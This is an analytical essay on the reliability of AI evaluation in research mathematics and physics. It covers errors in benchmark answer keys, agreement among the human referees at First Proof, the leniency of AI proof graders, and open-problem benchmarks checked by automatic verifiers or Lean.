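An AI system can work through 350 problems without anyone having to find 350 available specialists. It can also flag the line where it suspects an error, and an expert can check that line much faster than they could search the whole solution for mistakes.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) provides some evidence of how reliably a model can flag errors. Researchers used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in published AI papers. Human experts checked 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 83.2% of them. About one in six was a false alarm, so flags alone don't justify changing an answer key. The 83.2% figure also doesn't show how many mistakes the model missed.

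The FrontierMath counts suggest that an initial check can miss many faulty problems. The original check flagged about 117 of the 350 problems, and Epoch AI believed that most, but not all, of those flags were valid. It eventually corrected or removed 147 problems. Later AI checks or the human review therefore found at least 30 of these, and more if some of the original flags were false, unless the final count includes faults too minor for the original check to flag.

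Auditors leave a more systematic gap when they check only the items where a model disagrees with the key. They do this to save effort, and it works well for finding right answers that the key counts as wrong, but it misses items where the model made the same mistake as the author. Corrections from such an audit can therefore raise the model's score but never lower it.

Ansari and colleagues used this shortcut for four benchmarks but reviewed every selected problem in the other two. These are the results for the three sets that experts wrote from scratch, with GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over several attempts.

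| Benchmark | Problems experts reviewed | Found defective | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 98 of 202, all marked wrong | 86 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | all 50 | 30 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Only 20 of the 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark were free of faults, but GPT-5.6 Sol originally scored 61%, or about 30 problems. It must therefore have earned the equivalent of at least ten points on faulty problems, and an audit of only its failures would have missed at least some of those problems. Many of the faults were missing assumptions, and a model can often guess which assumption the author had in mind. So an answer that matches the key doesn't show that the question was well posed, and the ceiling of 1 − e applies only to faults that make a correct solver lose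 the point.

A model's agreement with the answer key is stronger evidence that the key is right when the answer is hard to guess. Besiroglu and colleagues designed FrontierMath's answers so that a guesser has less than a 1% chance of being right. If a model arrives at the same twelve-digit number as the problem's author, it has almost certainly confirmed the answer, unless both made the same mistake. On a multiple-choice exam, a confused model and a confused author will quite often choose the same wrong letter.

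Using a model to check the answer key of a benchmark it is also tested on may be unfair to other models. According to the Substack post, GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find many of FrontierMath's errors. A model in this role tends to catch errors where its own correct answers were marked wrong, while errors on problems that only a rival solved correctly stay in the key. Even so, a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5, led both parts of version 2 at its release. Using models from several developers to check the key would reduce the concern.

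An even better check is to draw items at random, regardless of how the models answered, and have a specialist solve each one before seeing the reference answer. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, Ansari and colleagues asked for a partial version of this check, in which reviewers first outlined their own approach. If specialists checked 40 random items this way and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 7%, or 14% if they catch only half of the errors. For problems at the level of FrontierMath, 40 such checks might take months of expert time.

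### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models had failed, which made its five-minute limit on checking solutions riskier. Even a perfect model fails a question with a wrong key, so this filter would tend to keep such questions.

Under a fifth of the logged attempts produced a question that passed this filter. If 3% of the attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 16% of the questions that remained. That happens to be close to the 15.4% disagreement rate in the exam's last audit, though human reviewers had by then cut the set to 2,500 questions. Any test that keeps only the questions AI models get wrong will concentrate errors in its answer key.

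Other auditors have reported higher figures for parts of the exam. The title of a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which Ansari and colleagues cite, puts the share of chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong at about 30%. In physics, the 86 defective questions make up 43% of the text-only total, even though nobody audited the 104 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had got right. The audits cover different subjects and define errors differently. The physicists counted a missing assumption as an error unless a reader could infer it with certainty.

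Some of the errors are obvious. One question about the angles between stars, as two observers see them, asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The reference answer was −√2. Since a cosine is never greater than 1, neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, so no angles could give a negative value. The reviewer traced the error to the last line of arithmetic and agreed with the model's answer, 2 − √2.

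The corrected physics score of 78.7%, however, depends on the experts being right that 86 of the 202 questions were defective, because they dropped those questions and repaired none. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score of 47.3% equals about 95.5 correct answers out of 202. The same number out of the remaining 116 would be 82%, slightly more than the model actually scored on them, so the entire rise comes from removing questions. In 13 cases, one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the model. If the third reviewer wrongly blamed the question in all 13, the corrected score would be about 71%, still far above 47%.

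CMT-Benchmark gives firmer evidence, since experts repaired 29 of its 30 defective problems and dropped only one. CritPt's results are the most puzzling. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% in the official grading of all 70 challenges, but 82.6% on the 56 audited ones with their wording unchanged. Leaving out the other 14 can't explain this, because even if the model had failed them all, its official score on the 56 would be only 40%. The difference must come mainly from the reference answers or the grading. CritPt's official answers are secret, so the auditors derived their own, with one reviewer per challenge and AI tools allowed. Ansari and colleagues suspect the official grading program, because they have seen other grading programs reject answers that differed only in algebraic form. But a reviewer who consults a model while writing the key may also adopt the model's answer, and outsiders can't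 tell the two explanations apart without the official answers.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made Humanity's Last Exam, have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. If the refined key is correct throughout, the other 32% are real failures. If a tenth of the questions still have wrong answers in the key, a model that answered everything correctly would score only 90%, and about a third of Claude's apparent failures would be due to errors in the key. Experts would have to check those failures, and a sample of the successes, to say which is nearer the truth.

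### When the system corrects the experts

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) consists of 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49. Several of those answers were first marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions.

The Wilson interval for 49 of 50 runs from 89% to 99.6%. Re-examining the apparent failures could only raise the score. But the answers are so hard to guess that agreement between the system and the expert is good evidence that both are right. The remaining risk is that they made the same mistake. The errors in the original key matter more. It was wrong on several of the 50 problems, and a system's 2% error rate can't be measured with a key that is wrong more often than that.

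FrontierMath Tier 4 may have reached the same stage. LLM Reference lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on version 2, from a run by Epoch AI in late September 2026. That score would have been practically impossible on the old key, which had a ceiling near 62%. If the system worked out the answers itself, matching all 41 private answers is stronger confirmation of the new key than any human review so far.

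OpenAI had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions, so we need to check whether its models had learned the answers. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an earlier run in which GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of those 28 problems and ten of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. A model that had learned the answers would have done better on the 28. This comparison can't be used for GPT-6.1 Sol, because it solved every problem in both groups.

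## How reliable are experts who grade by hand?

A faulty argument can end in a true statement, so a correct answer key is little help in marking proofs, and referees have to mark them instead. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a paper on peer review and computer-checked mathematics, argues that the public expects referees to guarantee correctness, which is what they are least able to guarantee when a proof is long. First Proof did not grade the first of its three 2026 batches, brought in referees for the second, and changed the marking system for the third.

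### February: each team finds its own graders

The organisers published the first ten problems on 5 February and the solutions just over a week later. Anyone could try the problems with any AI system, and mathematicians discussed the results on a public message board. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten, but that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. It was also sometimes hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done without a mathematician's help.

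Google DeepMind arranged its own grading of solutions from its Aletheia system, as Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*. Two versions of Aletheia each produced solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. The team asked at least two academic mathematicians about each problem, some of them partly affiliated with Google. The experts all agreed that the team's preferred solution was correct on five problems, and five out of seven agreed on Problem 8.

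Three outside specialists in symplectic geometry had already approved the solution to Problem 8 when a mathematician inside Google expressed reservations, and the team sought more opinions only after that. Three graders picked at random from the final seven would all approve 29% of the time, so a unanimous panel of three is weak evidence that a larger panel would agree. Seeking more opinions only in doubtful cases makes sense when experts are scarce, but it gives the most convincing solutions the least scrutiny, and one of those could easily contain a well-hidden error.

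The seven experts hardly disagreed about the mathematics. None of them found an error, and most thought parts of two steps were vague. They disagreed over whether the proof was publishable after minor revisions, which was the team's definition of "correct". Reducing that kind of disagreement requires a clearer definition, because extra graders can only measure it.

The total of six also depended on taking the better of the two versions' solutions to each problem. One version solved four problems and the other solved five, counting Problem 8. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own expertise to choose between the solutions.

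*RMA* (2026), which presents another AI system for research mathematics, describes a stricter way of regrading first-batch solutions. At least three mathematicians independently judged the solutions to each problem, which they saw in random order without knowing which system had written each one. They could decline problems outside their expertise.

### June: 30 referees and 39 solutions

For the second batch, First Proof ran the AI systems itself and brought 30 referees to Harvard for two days. It tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself, along with three harnesses, programs that call AI models many times and have them check one another's work. One harness, ProofCouncil, came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the other two came from UCLA and Princeton. Technical errors at OpenAI left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 solutions instead of 40.

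Two or three referees read each solution and chose one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. The first two counted as a pass. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees to call a revision minor if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the fault and that nobody would need to review the correction. The editors then combined the reports into one grade for each solution. They rated five solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected 19.

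Assuming eight-hour days, the referees had about 480 hours total, or 12 hours per solution. Howlett notes that journals typically take six months or more to review a proof. The AI systems' solutions were slow to read because they tended to spell out routine steps in great detail and skip over the hardest ones. One rejected solution to Problem 5 used a published theorem as if it held at every point, when it held only at almost every point. According to the editors, a non-expert would have struggled to find that error.

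The editors' summaries mention only a few disagreements between referees of the same solution:

- On ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1, one referee asked for minor revisions and another considered the proof essentially flawless. The second referee had noticed a misleading, possibly false description of the strategy but thought it did no harm, because no later step relied on it.
- On ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8, the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on a "fact" that isn't in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof, and came up with some ideas but concluded that it would take substantial work.
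- On ChatGPT's solution to Problem 10, all three referees recommended major revisions, but one placed it between that and rejection.

None of these disagreements was about whether a solution passed or failed. With no pass-fail disagreements in 39 solutions, the true rate of such disagreements could still be as high as 7%, by the same calculation as for a system that fails every problem. That limit assumes that the referees decided independently, but they met in person and, although told to make their own judgments, could ask one another to clarify the mathematics.

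The solutions that passed had very different faults. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 followed a published paper line by line in places, down to its labels, without citing it. The editors wrote that a journal would probably have immediately rejected a human author for this. The solution still passed with minor revisions, because the referees were told not to grade a correct and comprehensible proof lower than that, however bad its citations.

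### October: separate marks and a penalty for errors

In the third batch, the referees marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the correctness scale ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution counted as correct if its average score from two or three referees was at least 0.5. The table shows how many of the ten problems each system solved.

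| System | June | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| UCLA's harness | 5 | – |
| Princeton's harness | 1 | – |
| MerLean (academic team) | – | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5) | – | 3 |
| Humanize (with the open-weight model Kimi K3) | – | 0 |

The June run cost $3,186 for ProofCouncil, $4,799 for UCLA's harness, an estimated $1,014 for Princeton's, and $117 for ChatGPT alone. First Proof (2026), in its October press release, reports a new cost of $1,888 for ProofCouncil and a cost of $36 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about $210 and $5 per solved problem.

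Referees graded correctness, citations and exposition separately, which revealed weaknesses that a single grade would have hidden. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. Nine of ProofCouncil's ten proofs were correct, but a third of its responses got a negative average score for exposition.

First Proof introduced negative marks so that systems would rather give no answer than a wrong one. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and no answer earns 0. A system that is right with probability p can then expect

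p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above one half. Siege submitted five solutions, three of which passed, and declined the other five problems. It gets no credit for this restraint in the table, where a wrong proof and no proof both count as zero, yet a wrong proof costs referees hours of reading.

When the marks are averaged, a solution near the line can pass or fail depending on whether the organisers assigned it two referees or three. If two referees give 1 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the solution passes. If a third referee also gives 0, the average falls to 0.33 and it fails.

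According to the press release, ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems in October than in June. For ProofCouncil, this implies a June score of seven, which includes the problem it never answered but which the editors had thought it plausible that it would have passed. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the team's own account, leaves that problem out and counts six. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate, since the problems and the scoring changed. The improvement between batches is plausible, but part of it could come from easier problems or more lenient referees. Within the October batch, ProofCouncil's lead of nine to seven is too small to show that it is better.

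### A hard problem or a severe referee?

Statisticians who study exams distinguish three main sources of variation in marks: the person taking the exam, the item and the rater. Here the "person" is an AI system. The mark that referee r gives to system s on problem i is then

y_sir = μ + α_s + β_i + γ_r + ε_sir,

where μ is the overall average, α_s is the system's ability, β_i is how easy the problem is, γ_r is how lenient the referee is, and ε_sir covers everything else. Each source has a variance component, which measures how much it contributes to the spread of marks.

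Separating differences between problems from differences between referees requires referees who grade solutions to several problems. Each First Proof referee worked on only one. If every system scores 0.3 lower on one problem than on the others, that problem may be harder or its referees may be stricter, and the marks would look the same either way. Grading more solutions to the same problem wouldn't help. The same person would have to grade problems in different fields, such as computability theory and von Neumann algebras, which few people can do.

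Other information about difficulty is also unreliable. The mathematicians who wrote Problem 1 in the June batch took several days to solve it, while a referee thought that an expert who knew certain recent papers could do so in a few hours. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that it was unclear whether the problems no system solved were harder than the rest, though she thought they tended to be further from the published literature.

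The referees' written reports are more useful than their marks for judging reliability. On Problem 4, which every system failed, one solution cited a nonexistent theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, and another began with two false inequalities. No plausible referee would have passed those. More lenient referees might have graded Problems 8 and 10 differently, because some solutions there took promising but incomplete approaches. Passing every solution to those two problems that received major revisions, plus the one for which the referees debated that grade, would have raised some scores without changing the ranking. ProofCouncil would have had eight passes, UCLA and ChatGPT six each, and Princeton still one.

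Strict grading affects comparisons between systems less, because a strict panel lowers all the marks on its problem equally. It can still distort them when solutions to the same problem have different readers. If one of three referees marks 0.6 points lower than the other two, the average mark of a solution that all three read drops by 0.2 points. The average for a solution with two readers drops by 0.3 if the strict referee is one of them, and is unaffected otherwise. Having the same referees read every solution to a problem would remove this difference but require more reading.

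Extra referees do little for the accuracy of a system's overall score. If marks vary by σ_p between problems and by σ_r between referees of the same solution, the standard error over n problems with k referees each is

√[(σ_p² + σ_r²/k)/n].

If σ_p = 0.6 and σ_r = 0.4 on the October scale, ten problems with one referee each give a standard error of 0.23, and using three referees per problem reduces it only to 0.20. Assigning those 30 referees to 30 different problems would reduce it to 0.13. But organisers would have to find 30 suitable problems, each verdict would rest on one person's reading, and nobody could measure how often referees disagree.

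### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between two graders is a poor guide to their reliability, because they would sometimes agree by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two referees had each passed 17 of the 39 June solutions, as the editors did, and had agreed on 35. Observed agreement would be 90%, chance agreement 51%, and kappa 0.79. But the 95% Wilson interval for 35 out of 39 runs from 76% to 96%, which puts kappa between about 0.52 and 0.92. Researchers usually call the lower value moderate agreement and the upper one almost perfect. The 39 solutions also answer only ten problems, and if agreement on solutions to the same problem has a correlation of 0.3, they provide only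 as much information as 21 independent solutions. The range for kappa would then widen to 0.39 to 0.94.

Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad solutions. If both graders pass 90% of them, as the October panel did with ProofCouncil's, they would agree on 82% by chance, so the same observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. The graders may be just as careful, but there are too few bad proofs to test whether they can recognise one.

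Larger samples exist for competition problems. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into correct solutions from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade 48 of the results from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time, and were within one point 85% of the time and within two points 94% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76. The experts had a marking scheme and problems designed for strong secondary-school students, so graders of new research are unlikely to agree more often on fine distinctions. Agreeing on a simple pass or fail is easier, and Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90% for competitions.

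### What hiding the names leaves in place

The animal names on the solutions kept referees from favouring or punishing a company. Each referee also saw only one problem, so they had little chance to learn a system's style and recognise it in another.

Grading was only partly blind, because the editors who issued the final verdicts knew which system had written each solution. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given First Proof unrestricted donations, though none of the money goes to the editors. Publishing every referee report alongside the verdicts lets outsiders look for bias, but finalizing the verdicts before anyone reveals the systems' names would prevent it.

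Hiding the systems' names also doesn't prevent a problem's author from influencing the grading. Authors suggested referees, and the authors' quick opinions helped the editors decide how many referees a solution needed. One referee complained that a solution to Problem 2 omitted a paper, which the referee called "mine". The problem's author had written that paper, so the author was apparently also a referee. This person was probably the best judge available, but also the most likely to notice borrowing from their own work, and perhaps the least likely to question an assumption that a solution shared with the reference proof.

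The referees also knew that every solution came from an AI system, and they compared the solutions with one another, which can make a proof look better if the other three are bad. One report refers to the referee's review of "another, similar, AI solution". First Proof could have included the human proof under an animal name to test whether referees held it to the same standard, but a single expert had checked each human proof separately beforehand. Referees from a small field might have recognised the author anyway.

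### Borrowing judges from elsewhere

The official judges who marked AI solutions at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had marking schemes and hundreds of contestants' scripts on the same six problems, so an AI system's marks could be compared directly with those of human contestants. Ospanov and colleagues describe the ideal for such contests as several graders, a marking scheme and a procedure for resolving differences. Writing a marking scheme requires foreseeing the main routes to a solution, which is much harder in research. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5, the best-received proof in the June batch, took a different route from the authors' proof and might have lost marks under a scheme based on theirs.

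*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a collection of tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Staff judge AI systems' work on these tasks by the standard they expect of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models, none of which met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the grading criteria, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

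So Fable 5.2 earned about 82% of the marks but never did the job acceptably. A report can meet most of the criteria on a list and still lack the one finding that would make it useful. The graders do this work themselves, so they are well placed to notice when that finding is missing. But they apply Epoch AI's standard, and another employer might accept work that Epoch AI would send back. Referees in mathematics, by contrast, roughly agree on what counts as a proof.

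### Can AI systems take over the grading?

AI systems now write proofs far faster than people can check them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of 372 papers on open problems. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, which a computer can check, leaving some 216 without one. At the rate of First Proof's June meeting, checking those would take about 166 referees two days. If checking a solution takes 12 hours at $100 an hour, it costs over 300 times as much as writing one with GPT-6 Astra did in October.

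AI graders, an obvious remedy, have been too lenient in published tests. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 AI-written proofs at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Two experts graded each problem's solutions where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven AI models then graded the same proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, Claude Opus 4.5's marks were 0.18 too high and Llama 4 Maverick's were 0.36 too high.

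Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if it passed every proof the experts passed, it also passed at least about 70% of the proofs they failed, which makes it nearly useless for finding errors. These models are about a year old or more, and Llama was the worst of those whose bias the paper highlights, so newer graders may well do better.

AI graders improve with a better set-up. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) introduced ProofBench, which has expert scores for AI solutions to 145 olympiad problems. Its best AI grader used a strong model with a marking scheme for each problem, and combined several gradings. When the researchers used it to pick the best of several solutions, its choices were nearly as good as those based on the experts' scores. They did not test it on research problems, which rarely come with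 a marking scheme. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the paper on Google's *IMO-ProofBench*, calls its automatic grader a reasonable proxy but relies on human experts for its main results.

In the more recent test by Ospanov and colleagues, none of 20 AI models agreed with the expert grades as closely as the two experts agreed with each other. The researchers then had a model argue for each possible grade and judge the arguments repeatedly, spending more effort on the grades that looked most promising. This reduced the error by 14% compared with ProofBench's grader, but the test used solutions to only six problems, and people had planted the errors in those solutions.

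An AI grader can also object to the wrong thing in a research proof. One of Aletheia's two first-batch solutions to Problem 7 contained a hidden fatal error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that an AI checker was liable to object instead to a harmless assumption that specialists take for granted. To test whether the checker could find the real error, the researchers removed a second argument and stated the assumption explicitly. Someone who needs the checker because no specialist is available wouldn't know to make those changes.

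Model graders may also show favouritism. Hong found that models preferred their own work to better human work. A developer that uses an older model to grade its new one could therefore mistake a shared style for quality, even with the names hidden.

AI graders can still save experts' time by choosing what they read first. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that attempts many open problems and uses AI assessments to direct people to the most promising results. This is a good way to find correct proofs, but it can't establish the system's success rate, because the proofs that experts see are a biased selection and nobody checks whether the grader discarded good ones.

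To estimate a success rate, experts should grade a random sample, which also measures the AI grader's bias. Suppose an AI grader passes 60% of 200 solutions. On 40 others, chosen at random, experts fail 15% that the grader passed and otherwise agree with it. The corrected success rate is 60% − 15% = 45%. Its standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/40) ≈ 0.066,

or 6.6 percentage points, compared with 7.9 from the experts' 40 verdicts alone. The AI grader has saved the work of grading about 16 more solutions by hand. If it disagreed with the experts on only 5%, it would save about 60. These savings require a large pile of solutions, like OpenAI's 372 papers. A test with ten problems has no such pile, and its organisers would still need specialists to read nearly everything.

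## Can unsolved problems be used as a test?

A test needs neither an answer key nor referees if its solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while with pencil and paper, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and see that they work. In research mathematics, specialists may search for decades for an object that a computer could check in seconds. A test maker who writes a verifier for such a problem doesn't need to know whether a solution exists.

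### The missing polynomial

*FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which Epoch AI launched in January 2026, included a good example from number theory. The task, described in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois*, was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose Galois group is the Mathieu group M23 and whose coefficients are whole numbers with fewer than 100 digits.

A Galois group describes the symmetries among an equation's solutions, or roots. The equation (x² − 2)(x² − 3) = 0 has four roots: √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. There are 24 ways to rearrange them, but a rearrangement that puts √3 in place of √2 turns the true statement (√2)² = 2 into a false one. Only four rearrangements keep all such statements true: leaving every root in place, swapping √2 with −√2, swapping √3 with −√3, and making both swaps. These four form the equation's Galois group.

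A polynomial of degree 23 has 23 roots, and for a typical one all 2.6 × 10²² rearrangements of the roots are allowed. M23 is a set of only 10,200,960 rearrangements of 23 objects. It is one of the 26 "sporadic" groups, the finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. Mathematicians found equations for 25 of the 26 between 1984 and 1989, but not for M23. Before anyone found one for M23, Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 mathematicians had made serious attempts and that an expert might need 3 to 12 months.

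Checking a candidate is much easier. A program can replace each coefficient with its remainder on division by some prime number, then factor the resulting polynomial as far as possible. For all but a few primes, the degrees of the factors give the pattern of one rearrangement in the Galois group. Of the 1,255 ways to break 23 into whole-number parts, the rearrangements in M23 produce only 12. A candidate that splits into factors of degrees 22 and 1, for example, fails immediately. A typical polynomial shows an allowed pattern for about 6% of primes, so its chance of passing at ten random primes is less than one in a trillion. Passing this test doesn't prove that the Galois group is M23, but algebra software can supply a proof.

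In August 2026, Huang, Jackson and colleagues published a polynomial with Galois group M23 in *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q*. They could not have found it by blind search, because the smallest solution they list has coefficients of up to 11 digits and there are more than 10²⁴⁰ polynomials of that size. They used existing theory to narrow the search to seven geometric objects, computed these numerically, and found that one had the special property they needed. They call this miraculous and have no conceptual explanation for it. Some of their intermediate steps were approximations with no control on the error, which would be a serious weakness in an ordinary proof. It doesn't matter here because the final polynomial passes an exact check that doesn't depend on how they found it.

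### A benchmark without a score

Working mathematicians propose the problems for Open Problems, and a three-person editorial board (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) reviews their significance. The table gives the four tiers as defined in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, with examples from Epoch AI's launch announcement.

| Tier | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, with serious work by at least two independent teams | A construction for a family of Ramsey numbers |
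| Solid result | Typical good work for a strong researcher, seldom noticed outside the subfield | Surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
| Major advance | Most people in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | The M23 polynomial |
| Breakthrough | Most mathematicians in any area would want to know | A method to decide whether passing a knot's string through itself once can undo it |

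Each problem has its own verifier. Some verifiers only plug numbers into an equation. Others check a construction that should work for every whole number, and no program can try them all. For these problems, the solver submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on selected numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a search. Success is strong evidence of a general solution but not a proof. Epoch AI tests the verifiers on easier variants with known solutions, such as a polynomial for the smaller group M22.

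Epoch AI runs leading models on each problem four times. It retires a problem once anyone publishes a solution, because later systems could look it up. The remaining set keeps changing, so Epoch AI gives no percentage scores. Because it lists the problems before they are solved, it hopes to provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's mathematical successes (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

That denominator is a more reliable count of problems than of attempts. Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts in June 2026, according to its change log. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, though only OpenAI has done so. Buyers must report a success to Epoch AI, but the terms in the launch announcement include no requirement to report failures.

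### Who gets the credit?

The first AI solution came in March 2026. The problem, from the mathematician Will Brian, was to build large hypergraphs (sets of points with some groups of points marked) that lack a certain property. Brian and a colleague had conjectured the answer in 2019 but failed to prove it in several attempts. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then found that three other models, including one from Google and one from Anthropic, could also solve it at least some of the time. Recording only which model solved it first would therefore exaggerate the difference between these systems. Brian says in Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* that he had wondered whether such an approach was possible, so the method wasn't entirely new to him.

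In July, Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem after deciding that it wasn't notable enough. The decision is defensible because a conjecture from 2019 can't meet the ten-year minimum for the lowest tier. But Epoch AI had already removed another problem in March for a similar reason, and AI had produced a solution to that one too. If solved problems are re-examined more often than unsolved ones, the success rate will be biased downward. Suppose AI solves 6 of 50 problems and the organisers then remove three of the six as too minor. The success rate falls from 12% to about 6%, even though any equally minor problems among the 44 unsolved ones stay on the list.

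Credit for the M23 polynomial was harder to assign. The six mathematicians began work at a workshop in late May and dated their paper 8 August. They used three AI models to search the literature, write code, rule out approaches and devise strategies for the computation. One of the mathematicians said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans because it credited AI only when the core ideas unambiguously came from the AI.

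The next day, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square grid of 668 rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. A program can check one by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. An Anthropic researcher had reported the solution, crediting three people and the company's model Claude. Epoch AI said it would change its verdict if the people turned out to have contributed significantly to the core ideas.

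On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but didn't solve autonomously, and applied it to several solutions. It suggests that anyone who needs a simple division between human and AI solutions should count these as AI's. This reverses the old default for collaborations like the one on M23. Whether AI has made a "major advance" on this benchmark can depend on how these solutions are counted, and a verifier can't settle that because it checks only the polynomial.

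### Sixty-eight conjectures in Lean

Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, and a program like the one for M23 can't check such a proof. It could confirm a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but not a proof of the conjecture. FrontierMath Erdős requires proofs to be written in Lean so that a computer can check them.

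Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website about Erdős, taking only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. One of them, problem 1, dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, which has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

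Adamczewski and Bloom explain that a system has to prove or disprove the conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. The systems work without internet access but have an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A program called Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement, doesn't redefine any of the terms, and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. Lean lets programmers write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Comparator rejects any proof that relies on it. OpenAI reported a "sorry" count of zero for the ten Lean proofs it published in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

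Five systems each made one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. If all 340 attempts had produced written proofs, referees would have needed over 4,000 hours to read them at First Proof's rate of 12 hours each. With Comparator, people had to study only the successes. GPT-6 Astra, which scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 according to OpenAI, solved two of the conjectures, and the other four systems solved none.

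### How much luck is in one run?

GPT-6 Astra's further attempts outside the official protocol, often with more money, brought its total to five conjectures solved at least once.

| Problem | Subject | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (disproved) | Sets with distinct sums | 2 of 4 attempts | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 (disproved) | Colouring infinite networks | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
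| 126 (proved) | Prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 (proved) | Trees inside networks | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (proved) | Growth rates of networks | 1 of 3 | $617 |

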